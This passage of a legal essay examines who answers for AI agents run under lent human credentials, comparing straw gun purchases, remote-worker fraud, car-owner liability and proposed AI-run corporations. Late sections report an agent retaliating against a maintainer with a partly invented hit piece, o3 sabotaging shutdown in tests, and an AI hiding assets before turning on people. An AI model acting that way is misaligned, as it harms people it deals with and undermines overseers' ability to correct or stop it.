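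Abramski argued that his lie was harmless because his uncle, Alvarez, would have passed the check. The majority replied that the lie was material because the dealer could not have gone ahead with the sale if Abramski had told the truth. Alvarez wasn't in the shop, and the dealer had not identified him or checked his background. It was the dealer's job, not Abramski's, to use the background-check database and decide whether Alvarez was eligible. The majority also pointed out that many people who plan crimes can still buy guns legally, and could use straw buyers to keep their names out of the records.

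Four Supreme Court justices dissented. Justice Scalia wrote that if a father gives his son $10 to buy milk and eggs, nobody would say the shop sells them to the father. He also noted that the government allowed people to buy guns as gifts, for immediate resale or as raffle prizes, even though the dealer then checks someone who won't keep the gun. For about 25 years, the agency that enforces the law had not treated buying a gun for an eligible person as a crime. Scalia thought this left at least a reasonable doubt about what the law meant, and that Abramski should have had the benefit of it.

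On the records charge, Scalia objected that officials could make it a crime to lie about one's favourite colour just by asking about it on the form. The majority called this example "miles away from this case" because the buyer's identity was fundamental to the sale.

Scalia's reading of the word "person" is probably closer to everyday English. But the majority was right that checking the wrong person defeats the purpose of a check, even if the real buyer turns out to be harmless. A website that wants to know who is running an agent has the same reason to care about a false answer.

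### A separate offence for helping a dangerous buyer

Some people dismissed prosecutions over the form as "mere paperwork violations" that did too little to deter gun trafficking, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). Congress therefore created a separate offence in 2022, set out in the U.S. Code's *Straw purchasing of firearms* (2023). It applies to a person who knowingly buys a gun for someone else and knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, one of three things about them:

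- The law bars them from having a gun.
- They intend to use it in a felony, terrorism or drug trafficking.
- They intend to pass it on to someone in either of those groups.

The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, or 25 if the straw buyer knew or had reason to believe that someone would use the gun in such a crime.

Prosecutors don't need to prove a false statement, and the offence covers private sales, where there is no Form 4473. It would not cover what Abramski did, because his uncle was eligible to own a gun and nobody suggested the uncle was planning a crime. The offence depends on what the lender had reason to believe about the other person, as does Singapore's offence of disclosing a Singpass login.

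The question on the form has not stopped straw buying. Parsons (2026), in *How One ATF Proposal Could Supercharge Straw Purchasing*, reports that 40% of nearly 10,000 federal gun-trafficking investigations opened between 2017 and 2021 involved straw purchases. Those figures predate the new offence, so they don't show whether heavier sentences help, but they suggest that many people will give a false answer if they think nobody will find out.

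### The nail salon worker with 13 software jobs

Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, from Maryland, worked in a nail salon and had no software development experience. He told an FBI agent that a man calling himself William James had approached him through a mobile phone game (Gerut, 2025, *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs*). Vong said James told him he could "legally" make money by getting software jobs and giving James his login details.

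James was in Shenyang, China, and was probably North Korean, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. In January 2023 he applied in Vong's name for a job, open only to US citizens, at a Virginia technology company. The application listed a degree Vong didn't have and 16 years of experience as a developer.

Court records suggest that someone else posed as Vong in the first online interview. Vong himself attended the final interview, with the chief executive, and truthfully identified himself by holding up his own driving licence and US passport.

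The company assigned Vong to a Federal Aviation Administration contract and gave him a laptop. He installed software that let James control it from China. Over about four months, the company paid Vong more than $28,000, and he sent part of it abroad. He later admitted that he had gotten jobs with at least 13 companies between 2021 and 2024. Together they paid him more than $970,000.

Gerut explains that the Virginia company fired Vong after applying for a security clearance for him and learning that he might have another job. The chief executive did not show Vong's picture to the developer who had conducted the first interview until after the firing. The developer said Vong was not the man he had interviewed, or the man who had been attending the daily meetings.

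Vong pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which means agreeing with others to use electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception. In December 2025 a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He is to spend six months of that release in home confinement, according to the Justice Department's Maryland office.

The lies the prosecutors listed were about Vong's education, training and experience. Prosecutors could build a case on those lies without showing that anyone had asked him whether he would do the work himself. A man who shows his passport at a job interview also implies that he will do the job himself, and fraud law can cover misleading impressions as well as false answers.

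Showing that the software was good would not have helped Vong. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person can commit fraud by using a material lie to win a contract, even without intending to cause the other side financial loss.

### Lent identities and stolen ones

In November 2025 the Justice Department announced five more guilty pleas in cases about remote workers. Three came from Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay, who had lent their own identities. Between 2019 and 2022 they let workers apply for jobs in their names, knowing the workers were abroad. They also kept the employers' laptops at home and installed remote-access software so that the workers seemed to be in the United States.

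The employers' checks included video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, according to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. Travis, who was serving in the US Army, and Salazar took drug tests on behalf of the workers. A stolen login isn't enough to pass a drug test because someone has to take it in person, but the employers didn't ensure that this was the person who would do the job.

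The employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries, most of which went abroad. Travis received at least $51,397, Salazar $4,500 and Phagnasay $3,450. CyberScoop's *Trio sentenced for facilitating North Korean IT worker scheme from their homes* reports that in March 2026 Travis got 12 months in prison, and the other two each got three years' probation and a $2,000 fine.

The forfeiture orders were much more severe than the fines. The three orders total about $1,285,000, roughly the sum of the salaries, so the court seems to have ordered each man to forfeit everything employers paid in his name. Phagnasay has to forfeit nearly 200 times what he is known to have earned. This could strongly deter people from lending their identities for a small fee, but only if they hear about it before they agree.

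In other cases, the workers used people's identities without their consent. Ukrainian Oleksandr Didenko sold stolen American identities to overseas workers. He received a 60-month prison sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes how Christina Chapman helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US companies. The scheme involved 68 stolen identities, and investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home.

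| Defendant | Identities used | Offences admitted | Main sentence | Forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vong | His own | Wire fraud conspiracy | 15 months in prison | – |
| Travis | His own | Wire fraud conspiracy | 12 months in prison | $193,265 |
| Salazar | His own | Wire fraud conspiracy | 3 years' probation | $409,876 |
| Phagnasay | His own | Wire fraud conspiracy | 3 years' probation | $681,926 |
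| Didenko | Stolen | Wire fraud conspiracy, aggravated identity theft | 60 months in prison | Over $1.4 million |
| Chapman | Mostly stolen | Wire fraud conspiracy, aggravated identity theft, money-laundering conspiracy | 102 months in prison | $284,556 |

The thefts alone don't explain Chapman's much longer sentence, because her scheme was also far larger. But whether an identity was lent or stolen matters a great deal to the person whose name is on the job application. Vong was an offender, whereas the people whose identities Chapman's scheme stole were victims, and some of them had false income reported to the tax authorities in their names. An employer might not be able to tell the difference, since it sees a real American's details in both cases.

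### If an AI does the work

In March 2026, CyberScoop reported Microsoft's warning that North Korean groups were using AI tools to speed up and expand these schemes. Vong's case would have been much the same if an AI agent had written all of his software, because the claims about his degree and experience would still have been false.

A qualified programmer who gets a job with an honest application and then leaves all the work to an agent is much harder to prosecute. Unless the employer asked about using agents, he may not have told a lie. Many employers also want their staff to use AI. A programmer who reviews everything an agent writes can fairly say that he does the work himself, but it is hard to say how little he could review before that became false.

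The question should therefore be who gives the instructions. The answer is fairly clear in Vong's case, where a man in China was doing the job, and it would be just as clear if that man had delegated everything to software.

### What the marketplace would have to ask Dana

In version B, where Dana rents her credential to a stranger, she may not have lied to the marketplace. It asked who she was, and she answered truthfully by showing her driving licence.

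Suppose it also asks, "Will you be the one deciding what this account sells, and if not, who will?" Dana has already agreed to let the stranger run the account, but she says she will decide. A prosecutor then has the three things that mattered in *Abramski*: a question at the check, a materially false answer, and knowledge that it was false. Dana doesn't have to know that there is no camera, or even suspect that the stranger is dishonest. Most other ways of holding her accountable depend on what she knew or should have known about him, whereas she certainly knows that he runs the account.

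The question also distinguishes version B from versions A and C. In version A, Dana runs her own agent and can truthfully say so, even though the agent later invents a camera. In version C, a thief uses her credential without her knowledge, so any lie about who is in charge is the thief's.

Dana's answer is material only if it affects what the marketplace does. If the marketplace would check the stranger's identity before letting him sell, her lie causes it to check the wrong person, as Abramski's did. If it would have opened the account whatever she said, the question is closer to Scalia's example of asking about a favourite colour, where a false answer would be immaterial.

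Dana's answer might also be true in January but out of date by March, after she meets the stranger. Gun buyers fill in a new form when they go back for another gun, but a marketplace account can stay open for years. The marketplace would have to ask again whenever someone connects an agent or changes where the money goes. It could instead make Dana promise to report any change, but if she meant to keep that promise when she made it, breaking it later wouldn't make it a lie.

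The marketplace would also need to define its terms, as Form 4473 does. The current form lets people buy guns as gifts, but a purchase doesn't count as a gift if the recipient gave money, services or anything else of value for it, according to *Firearms Transactions and Straw Purchases* (2026) from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). A marketplace could similarly tell Dana that she must name the other person if anyone is paying her for the use of her account, which would make it hard for her to claim that she misunderstood the question.

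Finally, a human has to answer the question. If Dana's agent fills in the form and ticks "yes" without telling her, she hasn't knowingly said anything. The marketplace could avoid this by showing her the question during a live face check and recording her answer.

### Would the lie be a crime?

A false answer on Form 4473 is a crime because Congress made dealers responsible for checking buyers and made it illegal to deceive them. Congress has not given a private website's form the same status. Wire fraud may not fit Dana's case either. Vong deceived companies into paying him, but Dana receives rent from the stranger, who knows the truth, and she has no plan to take anyone else's money.

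English law may be stricter here. The Fraud Act 2006 covers people who dishonestly make a false statement to gain money, even if they make it to an automated system. The gain doesn't have to come from whoever they deceive, so Dana's rent might be enough.

Legislators could create an offence for agents like the one for gun sales. They should take Scalia's objection seriously, though, because websites can put anything in their forms, and many users tick boxes without reading the text. A safer law would require certain websites to ask one prescribed question about who is operating an agent, and would criminalise only knowingly false answers to it.

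The offence would be hard to detect before something went wrong. Abramski was caught through a receipt he had kept, and Vong seems to have been caught because he took on too many jobs. If Dana and the stranger say nothing, the marketplace may have no reason to doubt her answer until the buyer complains. The recorded answer would then spare prosecutors a long argument about what Dana suspected.

The buyer might also benefit if the marketplace published Dana's answer beside each listing. A buyer who paid $4,000 because they read on the page that Dana ran the account herself could sue her for deceit over that statement. They would not need to show that she knew about the camera, but they would have to persuade a court that they relied on her lie and lost money as a result.

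### When there is no lie to punish

Dana may not need to lie to a website that welcomes agents. AgentKit's proof shows that a unique human registered the agent's wallet, and in version B Dana did register it. If the website accepts any agent with a human behind it, she has met its requirement.

Banning agents would lead more people to lie about using them, but catching those lies would do little to identify people who rent their accounts to strangers, because people who use their own agents to sell furniture would have as much reason to lie. Allowing agents has the advantage of letting honest users tell the truth about their software, but the presence of an agent then no longer suggests that anything is wrong.

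Gun dealers may soon face a similar problem. In May 2026 ATF proposed letting either spouse fill in the form when one of them pays for a gun, provided they live at the same address and both may lawfully have guns. ATF argues that the form would still lead investigators to a responsible adult at the right address. The exceptions in the text of the proposed rule, *Straw purchases prohibited*, don't apply when someone buys a gun for a person who is barred from having one.

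Parsons, writing for a website run by the gun-control group Everytown, objects that the proposed rule would not require dealers to verify that a couple is married, lives together or is eligible. She describes an Ohio woman who obtained two guns from a pawn shop, each time declaring that the gun was for herself. The woman handed both to her husband, who had a robbery conviction. An employee found this suspicious and reported it. The woman would still be guilty under the proposed rule, but an employee who saw the same thing might take it for an ordinary family purchase.

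A website can avoid some of this by accepting the stranger's agent as long as Dana names him and he passes his own identity check. She could then honestly back someone else's agent, and would be lying only if she concealed him. If the stranger gave her a false name and she believed it, she would not be guilty, so the website would still have to check him itself.

This wouldn't work well with an anonymous proof, because prosecutors wouldn't know who had lied.

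Legislators could also make it an offence to lend an identity even when nobody lies. A law modelled on the 2022 gun offence would punish Dana for lending hers if she had reasonable cause to believe that the stranger was planning a crime, whether or not a website had asked her anything. Campaign-finance law goes further. The U.S. Code's *Contributions in name of another prohibited* (2014) bans people from donating in someone else's name or knowingly letting others use their name to donate. A rule that broad for AI agents would make Dana's case easy to decide, but it would also ban a woman from openly lending her account to her father's shopping agent.

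## The registered car: owners who must answer for or name the driver

Road traffic law allows people to lend their cars but still holds people accountable for how borrowed cars are driven. A witness to a hit-and-run may see only the number plate, which can be traced to the car's owner but doesn't show who was driving. Some laws therefore make the owner pay for the driver's mistakes, and others make the owner name the driver. Courts also hold people liable for lending a car to someone they know is unfit to drive.

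### Owners who pay

Until 1924, a New Yorker who lent out a car generally had to pay for a crash only if the driver was working for them. That year, the state passed what is now section 388 of its Vehicle and Traffic Law, *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner* (New York State Senate). The law makes owners liable for death, injury and property damage caused by the negligence of anyone who drives with their permission, even if the owners did nothing wrong.

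The New York Court of Appeals' *Murdza v. Zimmerman* (2003) gives two reasons for the law. Victims should have "recourse to a financially responsible defendant", and owners should choose drivers carefully. The New York City police supported the 1924 bill partly because they thought owners would look into their chauffeurs' character and habits, if only out of self-interest.

Often only the owner and the driver know whether the driver had permission, and the owner has a reason to deny it. So once a victim proves who owns the car, New York courts presume permission, and the owner needs substantial evidence to rebut that.

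Owners need to do more than say that their car was stolen or missing. In FindLaw's *Dombalic v. Cornelius* (2024), the owner of a car that hit a police vehicle swore that someone had stolen his car. The judges refused to dismiss the claim against him because his documents didn't adequately support his story. In New York Appellate Digest's *Testimony by the Vehicle Owner that His Vehicle Was “Missing”* (2015), nobody knew who had been driving, and the owner testified only that the car was "missing" at the time. He and his wife had the only keys, which were found in the car after the accident, and the presumption stood. The owner in New York Courts' *Tsadok v Veneziano* was more successful with testimony about who could use the car and on what terms.

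An owner can also rely on limits that the victim knew nothing about. A van hit Stanley Murdza as he crossed a street. A tobacco company had provided the van to the driver's girlfriend, an employee, and its handbook allowed only employees and their licensed spouses to drive it. The court held that the handbook protected the company, because a company can reasonably expect its staff to obey such rules. This result is much more favorable to the owner than *Towers*, where a company had to pay despite its private limits on its pilot's fuel card.

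The leasing companies that owned the van could not use the handbook in the same way. A business that rents cars to the public for profit should expect people other than the customer to drive them, so the court treated it as consenting to any driver its customer allowed, though it would not have to answer for a thief.

### The exemption for rental companies

Congress changed this in 2005 with the Graves Amendment, set out in govinfo's *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*. A business that rents or leases vehicles is no longer liable for a crash just because it owns the car. It can still be liable for its own negligence or criminal wrongdoing, and states can require it to carry insurance. The leasing companies in *Murdza* would probably be exempt today.

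A New Yorker who lends her car to a friend for free may have to pay for harm the friend causes with it, but a company that rents out thousands of cars doesn't. One argument for this exemption is that a rental company can't supervise its customers and would pass the cost on to all of them. But a similar exemption for lent identities would protect people who rent out their names as a business, while a daughter who lends hers to help her father would still be liable.

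Even without a special law, AI providers may end up in a similar position to rental companies. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

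### Keepers who must name the driver

Under section 172 of the UK's *Road Traffic Act 1988*, if the police allege that the driver of a car committed an offence, its keeper must tell them who was driving, normally within 28 days of a written request. Anyone else must also give them any information they have that could help identify the driver. Refusing is a crime, and it now carries six penalty points on the keeper's licence, according to Hodgkinsons' *Failure to Provide Driver Information*.

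A keeper has a defence if he shows that he didn't know who was driving and couldn't have found out with reasonable diligence. A company must also show that it kept no record of its drivers and that this was reasonable.

Gerard O'Halloran and Idris Francis challenged this law at the European Court of Human Rights in the *Case of O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007). In April 2000, a speed camera caught O'Halloran's car doing 69 miles an hour where the temporary limit was 40. He admitted he was driving, then tried unsuccessfully to keep the admission out of his trial. He received a £100 fine and six penalty points. Another camera caught Francis's car doing 47 in a 30 zone. He refused to name the driver and received three points and a £750 fine, which he said was much heavier than the fine he would have got for admitting to speeding.

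Both men argued that the law violated their right not to incriminate themselves. The court rejected their case by 15 votes to two. The judges accepted that threatening someone with a fine is direct compulsion, and that the court had found a violation in every earlier case where a suspect faced such compulsion. But they held that the right was not absolute, and that people who keep cars accept certain duties because cars can cause grave injury. The police could ask only who was driving, unlike under an Irish law the court had ruled against, which threatened suspects with prison unless they gave a full account of their movements. The keeper also had the diligence defence, and prosecutors still had to prove the speeding offence.

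Judge Pavlovschi dissented, pointing out that O'Halloran would not have been convicted without his own statement. He also asked why, if catching speeding drivers justified limiting the right to silence, catching murderers or terrorists wouldn't. Judge Myjer, who also dissented, preferred the approach of countries that presume the owner was driving unless the owner shows otherwise. That approach lets owners stay silent, but it could be harsher on an innocent owner who can't work out which relative took the car. In the UK, that owner could avoid conviction by showing that he had made a reasonable effort to find out.

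A law requiring identity lenders to name an agent's operator could probably meet some of the court's conditions, since it would also ask for one simple fact. But naming a car's borrower doesn't in itself admit a crime, because lending a car is legal. Where lending a credential is an offence, as it can be with Singpass, naming the operator could be a confession. Legislators could adapt the Canadian rule Pavlovschi cites, which bars prosecutors from using a witness's compelled answer against that witness, except in a prosecution for giving false or contradictory evidence.

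The penalty would also be hard to set. A person making thousands from fraud might pay a lender's £1,000 fine in return for the lender's silence, but a prison sentence would make the law more like the Irish one.

### Lending to someone unfit to drive

Negligent entrustment means handing a dangerous thing to someone the lender knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. NMOneSource's *Negligent entrustment of a motor vehicle*, a New Mexico jury instruction, requires a victim to prove five things:

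1. The defendant owned or controlled the vehicle.
2. The defendant allowed the driver to use it.
3. The defendant knew or should have known that the driver was likely to create an unreasonable risk of harm to others.
4. The driver was negligent.
5. The driver's negligence was a cause of the injury.

The driver has to be incompetent, which Kansas Courts' *Martell v Driscoll et al* defines as unable to drive with ordinary care because of age, inexperience, a physical or mental condition, or known reckless habits. Some courts extend liability beyond the car's owner. vLex's *Vince v. Wilson* mentions a father who was liable because he had funded a car for a son he knew was an irresponsible driver.

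Unlike section 388, this rule requires the lender to be at fault. It also limits the exemption for rental companies, because a company that rents a car to an obviously drunk customer is itself negligent.

### Is a faulty agent like a bad driver?

The usual American statement of the rule, in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, covers supplying an object for another person's use, and an AI agent isn't a person. If Dana gives her login to her own agent, knowing that it makes things up, she is more like someone who drives a car with bad brakes, and ordinary negligence law can cover that.

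Employment law offers another comparison in negligent hiring. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) gives the example of a shop manager who hires a known heavy drinker to make deliveries. The man assaults customers in their homes, and the manager is liable for choosing him. Dana also chooses her agent, and a court could ask what she knew about it at the time.

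Knowing that AI makes mistakes shouldn't be enough, because everyone knows that drivers make mistakes too. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a newspaper story about an agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. One purchase like that doesn't show that an agent is unfit to shop. But if Dana's agent had made up a bicycle the week before it made up the camera, her decision to leave it running would be hard to defend. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that negligence claims against users may become more relevant as agents' dangers become better known. Software updates complicate this because they might remove a known fault or introduce one that Dana has no reason to expect.

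Another problem for the buyer is that the *Restatement*'s rule covers physical harm, and the buyer has lost only money. Ramakrishnan, in an article on AI and tort law, wants courts to extend negligence to financial losses when a model's behavior closely resembles a serious wrong by a person. An invented camera seems a good example. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury hear such a case without further evidence of carelessness, so the buyer wouldn't have to pay for an expensive investigation of the model.

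### Why insurance matters

Making the owner liable is of little use if the owner has no money. Section 388 therefore requires the owner's insurance policy to cover that liability. An injured pedestrian in New York can collect from the insurer even if both the owner and the driver are poor.

LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that compulsory insurance for AI developers or deployers could do the same for victims of AI. *Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) proposes letting individuals insure their own agents and making cover compulsory for high-risk agents, such as those used in healthcare. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* (2026) would require agents in the top tier of a registry to post a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims.

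Werbach's scheme relies on incentives instead of a government mandate. Incentives could work when a buyer can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but as *How to Count AIs* points out, a pedestrian doesn't choose which vehicle hits them. People who want to hide also have no reason to join a voluntary scheme.

Insurance can also make people careless, since someone else pays for their mistakes. Yao would therefore combine it with liability rules that reward precautions. An insurer could raise an identity lender's premium for each agent she backs and refuse to cover operators whose names she hasn't checked.

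The insurance would be hard to price because a flaw in a popular agent could cause thousands of losses at once, whereas most car crashes are separate events. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* reports that researchers found 341 malicious exploits in a marketplace for agents' add-on skills, and that these had compromised more than 9,000 installations. An insurer that had covered many of those users could have faced all their claims in the same month.

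### Number plates for agents

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that making users or developers strictly liable would work only if the law also required every agent to have a public link to an accountable person or company. Otherwise, a victim wouldn't know whom to sue. Hadfield would also make it illegal for businesses to deal with an agent without checking its registration, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country. A regulator could then disable a dangerous agent by cancelling its registration.

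Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registry system that 25 experts discussed at a workshop in August 2026. The registry would give each agent an identifier that works like a number plate. Most people would learn little from it, but someone with a good reason could ask the registry to trace the agent to a responsible person or company. A neutral third party could hold sensitive details and release them through a legal process if the agent caused harm. The registry could also record who the agent acts for, what it may do and who gave it permission.

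This would be much more useful to the camera's buyer than AgentKit's anonymous proof. But if the stranger registers the agent under Dana's name, the registration would identify only Dana, so a rule would still have to require her to pay or name the operator. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests imposing liability on those who design, deploy and supervise agents. Dana could argue that she did none of these things in version B, but a rule like New York's would apply because she gave permission.

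### Dana's sale under an owner-pays rule

To extend section 388 to credentials, New York's legislature would have to rewrite much of it. The present law covers negligent driving, but the stranger in version B commits deliberate fraud, and in version A the agent may be the only one that made a mistake. The new law would also have to cover purely financial losses.

With those changes, Dana would have to refund the $4,000 in version A. She would be like an owner driving her own car.

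Dana would have to pay in version B too, because she let the stranger use her credential. She might produce a message telling him to sell only genuine goods, and New York courts have excused car owners whose drivers broke a condition, such as staying within a certain area. But Dana rents out her identity, so the court's older reasoning about rental companies fits her better, and her private conditions shouldn't count against the buyer. She could try to recover the money from the stranger, so she has good reason to find out who he is before she accepts his fee.

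The presumption would be hardest on Dana in version C. The buyer would only have to show that the listing came from her credential. A valid login with no sign of a break-in looks rather like a supposedly missing car with the keys still in it, so Dana would need more than a denial, such as a prompt report to the police or a record of a login from an unfamiliar device. If a relative had used her PIN, a court might also suspect that she had given permission.

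New York's presumption is nearly the opposite of the German approach, which left the bidder to prove who had posted the bar listing. The presumption makes sense when the credential is hard to steal and the lender has insurance. If neither is true, the victim of a theft could have to pay for the thief's fraud.

### What records would a lender need?

Under a duty like section 172, Dana would have to name the stranger in version B. To do so, she would need to have kept:

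- his legal name and address, with a note of how she checked them;
- a list of the agents, keys or logins covered by her permission;
- the times when his access began and ended;
- a log that connects each action to one operator's access.

A car has only one driver at a time, but several agents can use the same account in the same minute, so without the log, the list of names wouldn't show whose agent had offered the camera. Dana would need a similar log to supervise the agent the way a nominee director must supervise a company.

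The diligence defence would need to be stricter for paid lenders than it is for ordinary motorists. If Dana never asked who the stranger was, she might truthfully say that she could not find out his name now, however hard she tried. Legislators could prevent this by requiring paid lenders, like companies that keep cars, to justify a lack of records. A woman who lends her identity to help her father with his shopping should still be able to rely on the ordinary defence.

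In version A, Dana would name herself as the operator. In version C, she could hand over her login history and say she didn't know who had used her account. That should be enough unless there is evidence that she was careless or gave permission.

Section 172 lets only the police ask the owner who was driving. A similar law for agents should let a court order the lender to tell the buyer who was running the agent, since the police may not investigate a $4,000 loss.

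### Where the comparison fails

Cars are fairly easy to control because their number is limited, nobody can copy one in a second, and the police can stop one and look at the driver. But an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent under one credential from another country. Hadfield and colleagues say a registry would have to keep track of agents that split, merge or exist for only 20 milliseconds. If a copy disappears before anyone reads its plate, the plate might be useless unless the registry also records who started the copy.

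The plate identifies the car's owner, and the driver needs a separate licence. AgentKit checks only the human who registers the agent. If websites also required the operator to pass an identity check, the stranger in version B would have to reveal his identity, use a false one or find a second person willing to lend theirs.

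## Proposals to make the agent itself liable

The rules on cars, companies, cards and guns all depend on finding a human to hold accountable, but victims sometimes can't find one. Some scholars therefore propose making the agent itself liable and giving it money of its own that a court could take.

### An agent nobody answered for

An incident in February 2026 shows why these proposals attract interest. Scott Shambaugh describes it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog. He helps to run matplotlib, a free tool for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved, so he rejected a change submitted by a coding agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then looked him up online and published a post calling him a prejudiced gatekeeper who felt threatened by AI. It made up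 some of the details. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side.

At first nobody claimed the agent, and Shambaugh had no practical way to find out who had set it up. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on their own computer without registering.

The operator came forward anonymously after six days. According to a later post by Shambaugh, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it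 appeared.

Nobody can verify this. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, so it is unclear which lines the operator wrote.

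Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's account on GitHub, where it had submitted code, went inactive. The AI Incident Database lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

MJ Rathbun wasn't using a verified person's credential, so Shambaugh didn't have a lender like Dana to complain to. Someone in his position needs either a way to find the operator or something else to bring a claim against.

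### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein treat these as separate problems. *Thin identity* ties each of an AI's actions to a human, the link Shambaugh was missing. *Thick identity* identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting entity with reasonably consistent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever caused the harm.

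They illustrate the difference with a story set in 2030. A man asks his AI assistant to speed up his home internet. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source agents to look at nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to his door, because his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection. Thin identity would show which human each agent was working for, while thick identity would show whether the seventeen copies should count as one agent or seventeen.

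The number of agents matters if the law is meant to deter them directly. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't change how Betty behaves. If the twins want exactly the same things, punishing only Anna fails because Betty can still pursue their shared goals. Fining one copy of an agent could fail for either reason.

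They also explain that finding the human isn't always enough, because that person may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful user can't predict or watch everything an agent does, just as Walmart can't prevent every crime by its employees. When an employee commits murder, courts punish the employee and also consider whether Walmart was at fault. They want courts to have the same option with AI.

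### How an A-corp would work

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It would work like this:

1. One or more identifiable humans set up the company and disclose that they own it. If they sell it, the sale takes effect only once it appears in a public record.
2. The company receives a unique number, much like a passport number. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
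3. The owner gives an AI manager a digital certificate with a private key, which lets the manager spend the company's money and sign its contracts.
4. The manager can issue narrower permissions, called tokens, to other AIs. One might be allowed to look at network settings without changing them, and another to spend up to $100.
5. A bank or seller checks the token against a public registry. If the token doesn't cover the transaction, it fails.
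6. The law treats anything an AI does with a valid token as the company's own act. Without one, the company has legally done nothing.
7. If the company breaks a contract or harms someone, the victim can sue it, and a court can take its assets.

This would have settled most of the argument over the agent that promised 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship at Davos. The organisers could have checked whether the agent's token allowed it to spend that much. If it did, the company would have owed the money even if the agent had misunderstood its instructions.

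The owner would normally lose only what she had put into the company. A court could make her pay more if she had given the company too little money, mixed its money with her own or used it to hide a fraud. She would also be personally liable if she had told the AI to do something wrong.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would use A-corps voluntarily, partly because many businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They think the law should eventually require agents to act through A-corps when dealing with the public, and businesses to check the A-corps' certificates. A buyer would normally see only the certificate, but investigators could get the owner's name when they needed it, much as a card issuer knows who holds a card but the shop may not.

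People acting for themselves wouldn't need a certificate, which leaves a large loophole because an agent that controls Dana's browser can pass for her. The requirement would be easiest to enforce against agents that disclose they are AI, as MJ Rathbun did, so it would give operators a new reason to borrow a human's login.

### Would losing money change what an agent does?

The case for A-corps depends on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. The thesis is that an AI needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve any goal. If the A-corp holds those resources, a court can make the goal harder to reach by seizing them. An AI manager that is good at pursuing its goal should therefore avoid fraud, even if it feels no fear and has no respect for the law.

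The same pressure should make the manager careful about whom it trusts. Suppose one copy of an AI controls an A-corp and is trying to book a flight to Istanbul, while another copy has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second research taxis to the airport but not spend any money. Some managers will trust the wrong copies, and their A-corps will go broke. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with consistent goals, so nobody would have to work out whether a group of copies is one agent.

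Some proponents of making the agent itself liable have built a simulation in which language models change their choices as the legal penalties change. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often after being told they would never run again.

These results suggest that models react to consequences described to them, but they don't show that an agent would foresee a lawsuit while writing a camera listing. In version A, Dana's agent may not register that the camera doesn't exist. If so, a penalty for fraud gives it no reason to stop. The threat could still help if it led the AI manager to check listings against a list of what Dana owns. But Dana could set up that check herself, and ordinary liability already gives her a reason to.

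Arbel and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that they treat software as if it had feelings. They reply that for penalties to work, an AI only has to behave as though it has goals, and this seems right.

Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough money and power to turn against people, and that A-corps would help it get rich. They respond that courts could see and seize an A-corp's assets, and that a lawful way to earn money would make breaking the law less attractive. This response is less convincing, because an AI planning to turn on people would have good reason to hide its assets first.

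Finally, A-corps might come to own much of the economy. Proponents point out that governments could tax A-corps, and that without them the profits might go to a few AI companies anyway.

They also promise to discuss single catastrophic harms and agents that switch identities to escape punishment, but their replies cover neither. They suggest in a footnote that the cost of registering and funding each A-corp would discourage people from creating too many. That might stop someone from creating a million, but not a fraudster who makes more from each A-corp than a new one costs. In a catastrophe, an A-corp can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds its assets.

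### Could the owner be just another nominee?

An A-corp solves the thin identity problem only if the registered owner is the person behind it. Arbel and colleagues don't discuss owners who lend their names.

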